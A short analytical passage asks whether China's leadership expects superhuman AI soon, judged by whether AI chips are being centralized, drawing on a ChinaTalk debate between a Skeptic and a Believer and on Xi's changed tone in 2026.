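If Xi secretly expected superhuman AI soon, he would have a strong reason to concentrate China's scattered AI chips in a few enormous computing centres, and that spending would be harder to disguise than the belief. ChinaTalk's Skeptic saw the opposite in early 2025, with chips spread across small and often underused sites. An industry ministry funding round for 通用人工智能 described data centres with just 1,024 AI chips and grouped the subject with the metaverse. The Believer answered that American export controls had left China short of chips.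 The Skeptic replied that China had added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024 alone, enough for several very large centres.

ChinaTalk also said it would change its verdict if the government or major investors radically centralized resources while changing their tone in public. Xi's tone has changed since then, most clearly in July 2026, but his speeches don't show whether the government or investors have centralized resources such as chips.
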